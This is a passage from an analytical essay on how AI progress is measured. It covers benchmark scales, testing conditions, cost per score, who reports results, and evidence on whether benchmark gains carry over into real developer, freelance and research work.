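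Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer tests may be steeper and the equation may correct properly for that. The older tests also suggest that an artefact isn't the whole explanation. MATH dates from 2021, so nobody could have designed it around reasoning models, yet in log-odds its leading scores also rose about twice as fast after GPT-4o as before it. However, developers may have kept reporting MATH results because those models did well. On the seam in METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same growth rate from 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks, but their data ended before most of the faster growth.

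A more direct test would be to refit the index using only older benchmarks. Lewis did not try this because so few scores would remain that noise could hide even a real acceleration.

### What the replies answer

A reader commenting on Lewis's post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, which is much the same as what Lewis had said in the post. The objection resolves the apparent conflict between the two charts, but a rule for converting points into hours does not show whether ability rises in proportion to either.

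Another reader there makes a better defence of the measures, arguing that engineers judge a measurement by how well it predicts the outcomes they need, and keep checking that it still does. The index does well by this standard on benchmarks. It estimates how a model would score on tests it has not taken, and in Epoch's April 2026 analysis, trends fitted to early data predicted later values, so the index is not arbitrary. However, accurate forecasts cannot show which scale has the right distances, because a forecast of 148 points in the example above is equivalent to a forecast of 2 hours 40 minutes.

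The forecasts are also sometimes wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points, or 3% of the score, above the trend that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models. Converted into time horizons, that gap is a factor of 2.5.

A further defence is that different tests rank models in much the same order. Ho and colleagues found that their method gave a plausible ranking that matched their experience of using the models. This is good evidence that the tests have something in common, though perhaps weaker than the number of tests suggests, because benchmarks are not very independent of one another. Lizka guesses that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend could be worth about three separate data points.

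Two scales can also rank models in almost the same order and still give very different rates of progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a capability scale similar to Epoch's to 4,605 scores from 782 models, then used it to estimate how fast the price of a given capability was falling. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of them showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order). But the part of the price fall that came from rising capability shrank by about half under two of three statistical treatments. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

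Extrapolating a trend is also risky when its units are familiar. One commenter on Lewis's post likes revenue as a measure, but notes that at the current growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Some useful comparisons need only scores that rank models in the right order. Lizka mentions, as examples, how far one group of models lags behind another and how fast the cost of a given level of performance falls. If open models reach a certain score eight months after closed ones, the lag is eight months regardless of how the scale spaces the scores.

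### Different conditions for each generation

Scores from 2022 and 2026 would not be comparable even on a perfect scale, because testing conditions changed. Testers typically showed early models a few solved examples and scored one short answer. Later models reason at length, and many can run code, search the web or make several attempts. Some of the difference in scores therefore comes from the conditions.

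Better prompts and a vote over 40 answers raised text-davinci-003's GSM8K score from 15.9% to 78.1%, a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, with no change to the model. The best GSM8K scores rose by about 1.6 in log-odds a year between 2021 and 2023, so this gain was equivalent to almost two years of progress at the frontier.

Scaffolds similarly affect agents' scores, but the size of the effect changes from one generation of models to the next. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite varied tenfold depending on the scaffold, but by early 2026 an elaborate scaffold added only about four points on SWE-bench Verified. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) had predicted a much larger gain. If elaborate scaffolds help newer models less, progress looks faster when every model gets a simple scaffold than when each gets the best one available. Simple scaffolds are better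 for isolating changes in the models, while the best available scaffolds are better for tracking what people could do with them.

Testers cannot always compare old and new models by giving them the same test. Epoch AI tried to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. For example, the reasoning model o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. On three harder tests, Epoch could not find results for the first version of GPT-4, so it used later versions, one of them from April 2024. The gains it reports on those tests are therefore rough lower bounds.

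The index has the same weakness because it takes its scores from many testers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a model's estimated capability can depend on how people tested it, and suggest building shared testing infrastructure to make the scores comparable.

### The price of a score

Cost also complicates the comparison, because a system can often score higher when more money is spent on each question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

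Progress therefore has at least two rates, one for the best score at any price and one for the best score within a fixed budget. They would match only if the leading systems always cost the same to run. The First Proof test gives an idea of how far apart they can be. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems, while a system that called it many times solved nine, at 52 times the cost. If the price of solving such problems also falls 13-fold a year, then about a year and a half after the test, solving nine will cost what solving seven did in the test.

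The wait could be shorter, because prices fall fastest at the start. Roodman and Bye find that the price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for performance that nobody else offers. The rate also varies by subject, from games (7- to 10-fold a year) to mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

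Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of MATH problems but only a 3.2-fold fall on the 2024 AIME. Zhu puts the fall at about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, which is less than twofold.

Zhu's figure and Epoch's probably differ mostly because they measure different prices. Zhu tracks list prices per token across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of answering a question at a given standard. A model that needs half as many tokens at the same price per token lowers the cost per answer but not the list price. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, but those data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's result.

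In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period, so the fall reached customers entirely through new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Prices may not reflect costs, though. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been making large losses, so their investors may be subsidizing part of the fall.

### Who does the measuring

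Developers benefit from high scores and know best how to get them from their own models. Zhu traced the sources of the scores in the capability scale and found that developers had reported 26% of them, Epoch had measured 23%, other leaderboards had supplied 34%, and the rest had no clear source. The developers' share was 40% on the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones, which matter most for long-run comparisons, and 19% on the others.

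OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch later reported 10%. That gap is 1.1 in log-odds, or about four months of progress at the rate scores on those tiers were rising.

Mixing the two sources would distort the trend as well as the level. A chart that began with OpenAI's figure from December 2024 and continued with Epoch's 25% for GPT-5 in September 2025 would show no progress over nine months, even though Epoch's own tests show a rise from 10% to 25% in the last five.

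Testing every model in the same way also makes rivals easier to compare. Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that GPT-5 scored in about the same range as Gemini and Grok when Epoch tested all of them on GPQA. But outside testers can set their limits too low. Epoch's FrontierMath scores from before it raised its token limit may have understated what the models could do.

### When companies release their models

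GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they felt it improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Epoch AI found large gains from both steps. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The comparison between the two steps depends on the scale, as the table shows. The index figure comes from a passage by Ho and colleagues that Lewis quotes, and Lewis also gives the figure in minutes.

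| Measure | GPT-4 to GPT-5, if GPT-3 to GPT-4 counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| Doublings of the time horizon | 0.9 |
| Capability index | Possibly 2 |
| Minutes of time horizon | About 30 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is not much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by any of these figures. Ho and colleagues offer two explanations for the public's impression that it was. The index may be unreliable for early models, which have few scores, and OpenAI released more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's later scores support the second explanation. They put GPT-4 at 126 points, o3 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. Because o3 came out four months before GPT-5, users had already seen 21 of the 24 points of improvement. The Center for AI Safety wrote at the launch that GPT-5 was not a step change over OpenAI's recent models, and that nobody should have expected one.

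Lewis's simpler explanation for the mismatch is that the index's distances come from its assumptions and need not match how impressive people find a model. Both accounts can be true, but only the one about release dates explains why people found GPT-5 in particular underwhelming.

Release schedules can also distort measures based only on rank. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Part of this faster turnover may reflect more competitors and smaller, more frequent updates rather than faster progress. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has built a much stronger model while every other company has given up. Releasing that model in one go would change the record once, while releasing 100 intermediate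 versions first would change it about 100 times over the same period without making the final model any better.

Scores for released models also leave out systems that companies have not released, such as those that reached Olympiad gold in July 2025 or the Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts.

A constant delay between building a model and releasing it makes public results appear later without changing how fast they improve, but a changing delay also affects the apparent rate of progress. If a company's internal models improved by 14 index points a year, and its delay grew from two months to five over one year, the public would see only nine months' worth of improvement in that year, or 10.5 points. Progress would seem to have slowed by a quarter.

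## Whether benchmark gains show up in real work

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. In the first half of 2025, experienced programmers took longer to finish their own work with access to AI tools than without it. AI has since become more useful at work, but models still do worse there than one would expect from their benchmark scores, and researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing.

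### METR's trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, so that they could not save it for the tasks that suited it best. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

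The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence, even just after they have done the work.

The slowdown is easier to reconcile with the benchmarks because the developers were maintainers. On a few software repairs, the contractors whose completion times METR used to calculate time horizons took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon corresponded to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. Writing instructions for a model and checking its answer could easily take longer than that.

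METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR thinks the true saving was larger, because developers kept some of the work best suited to AI out of the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

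This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves a quarter of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

Timing the work had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not easily say how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

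METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration", but in its full account of the trial METR describes the data as only very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data and finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. The reanalysis deliberately favours high estimates to see how much of the speed-up selection might be hiding, so 25% is not a best guess. The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is consistent with models improving over the same months, though the developers had also had more practice with the tools.

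### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Agents can also finish a task quickly but produce work that people don't want to use. METR (2026) checked how many of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's hidden tests would be accepted by the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

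Maintainers do not always agree with one another, and might reject a human patch that their project had merged. METR therefore also had them review human patches and used the results as a baseline. For example, if they accepted 80% of the human patches and 40% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted score would be 50%. According to daily.dev, the share of agents' patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's score.

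Untidy code was one reason for rejection, but many of the patches broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the underlying problem. The tests had missed these faults, as HumanEval's original tests had missed faults in some of GPT-4's solutions.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the patch. METR therefore does not treat the result as evidence of a basic limit on what the models can do. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only another round of revision.

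Halving every score would not change how many times better the models had become. But METR also found signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the benchmark score. This evidence is weaker than the main result and covers only agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. If the pattern holds for later models, SWE-bench overstated how fast models improved as well as how capable they were.

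### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 use tasks from paid jobs, but their results differ sharply. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a slide deck. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

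Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, with 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so if there were any ties, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if a fifth of the comparisons were ties and the model won half of the rest, it would score 60%.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and video. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

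The results differ sharply even for the same model. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The projects are longer, averaging about 29 hours, but length alone does not explain the difference. METR's first results for GPT-5 imply that its success rate falls from 29% on seven-hour tasks to 11% on 29-hour tasks, a smaller drop. This is only a rough guide because METR's tasks are mostly software.

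The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval gives the model the files it needs and usually asks for a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models can produce by writing text and code. Many freelance projects require a model to judge whether a drawing looks good enough or a piece of audio sounds good enough, and to deliver a complete set of files that work together. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the most common reasons for failure were work below a professional standard (45.6% of failures) and incomplete or malformed files (35.7%).

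The 2.5% figure dates from October 2025, so it covers no models released in 2026. It shows that AI can score high on one kind of paid work and fail almost completely at another, but not how many of the projects an agent could complete in November 2026.

The choice of occupations also affects the results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that a test of the strongest models should concentrate on fields where customers would pay for them. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. Such a test is better for following the most valuable uses of AI, but less useful for judging how AI performs in the average office job.

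### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues tested six AI models on 11 tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI's own employees. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

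Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. The models may have met mostly the easier criteria, so they were not necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

The missing third matters because one error can lead a reader to a false conclusion, even when the rest of the work is good. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 packed too much information into its graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

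The models did best on coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, none met the standard for employees.

That result is slightly too harsh, because Epoch had dropped chart-making from the test on the grounds that Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. If it keeps removing tasks as models master them, the number of tasks completed to its standard will stay near zero however much the models improve. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho had tried to automate his own work, and AI failed every task.

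### METR's judgment tasks

METR also tested models on work without a checkable answer when it updated its time horizons in November. Kinniment and colleagues reported the results alongside TH2, the new set of longer tasks. In one task, models designed tests of AI that METR might use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

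Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design could score just above the bar and still not be worth using. Faisal describes the result this way, saying the designs were promising but not good enough for METR to adopt.

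The weakness probably arises because reinforcement learning depends on checkable results. Researchers may need months to find out whether a new line of research was a good idea, so developers can give models far less practice at such judgments than at writing code. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but this does not show how much its judgment had improved.

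METR had only a few judgment tasks, and its staff's scores are harder to reproduce than automatic test results. Still, the change from clearly below the standard to borderline is real progress on the kind of work that should be hardest to train for. The scores span only one year and use a coarse scale, so they are not enough to estimate a doubling time.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

The largest body of evidence from everyday work comes from OpenAI, whose researchers hand many of their tasks to agents. The company published its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

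In log-odds, these gains are 1.8 and 2.2 a year. OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified rose at almost exactly those rates between their launch and 2026.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of time horizons on OpenAI's own work. The estimates in the table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

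| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, would have grown almost fourfold in that time. OpenAI's horizon at 50% success is far shorter than METR's and grew somewhat more slowly, and at 80% success it hardly grew. Naam uses the 80% threshold to argue that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmarks, and Faisal gives Naam's estimate for OpenAI as an adjusted 16 minutes, which matches the table. The choice of threshold therefore explains much of the apparent conflict between Naam's pessimistic conclusion and OpenAI's doubled success rate.

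An 80% horizon is also sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, an objection that Naam lists among the responses to his article. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%.

OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Suppose they gave agents 100 tasks in March and 23 succeeded. If they then learned to recognise 50 of the 77 failures in advance and kept those tasks for themselves, the success rate would double to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers could also have handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would have lowered the success rate. OpenAI's figures cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in which tasks were delegated.

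In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as before, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures measure activity and spending rather than useful results. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep access to the best agents, but the first developer trial showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

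OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". When interviewers asked about a sample of research ideas, staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released two months later.

Anthropic uses a different measure, which gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself produced some of the ratings, and the measure does not count how often the work succeeded, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's success rates. It does suggest that delegation grew at more than one company.

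### Two readings of the gap

This evidence could mean that performance on real work lags behind benchmark scores but rises with them, as METR's earlier results on messy tasks suggested. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects.

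Under either reading, models should do worse at work than on benchmarks, so Epoch's staff test and the maintainers' rejection of half the patches don't show which is right. The readings differ on whether the gap is growing, and only repeated measurements can show that.

OpenAI's success rates favour the first reading, at least for research tasks that a person can hand over with clear instructions. METR's test-design task supports it too. A widening gap requires slow progress on open-ended work, and a move from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year is not obviously slow. The nearly flat 80% horizon at OpenAI favours the second reading, as do the signs that maintainers' approval rose more slowly than SWE-bench scores. Epoch AI found its clearest evidence of acceleration in mathematics and programming, which also fits the second reading.

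The two sides of this evidence mostly concern different things. Agents are completing more of the long tasks people give them, but the share of work that nobody needs to check has grown much less. Employers who review every result would already have noticed the improvement, while those who want to stop reviewing would have noticed little change.

There is too little data on judgment itself to choose between the interpretations. A better test would be to give models from 2025 and 2026 the same open-ended tasks and have the same experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.
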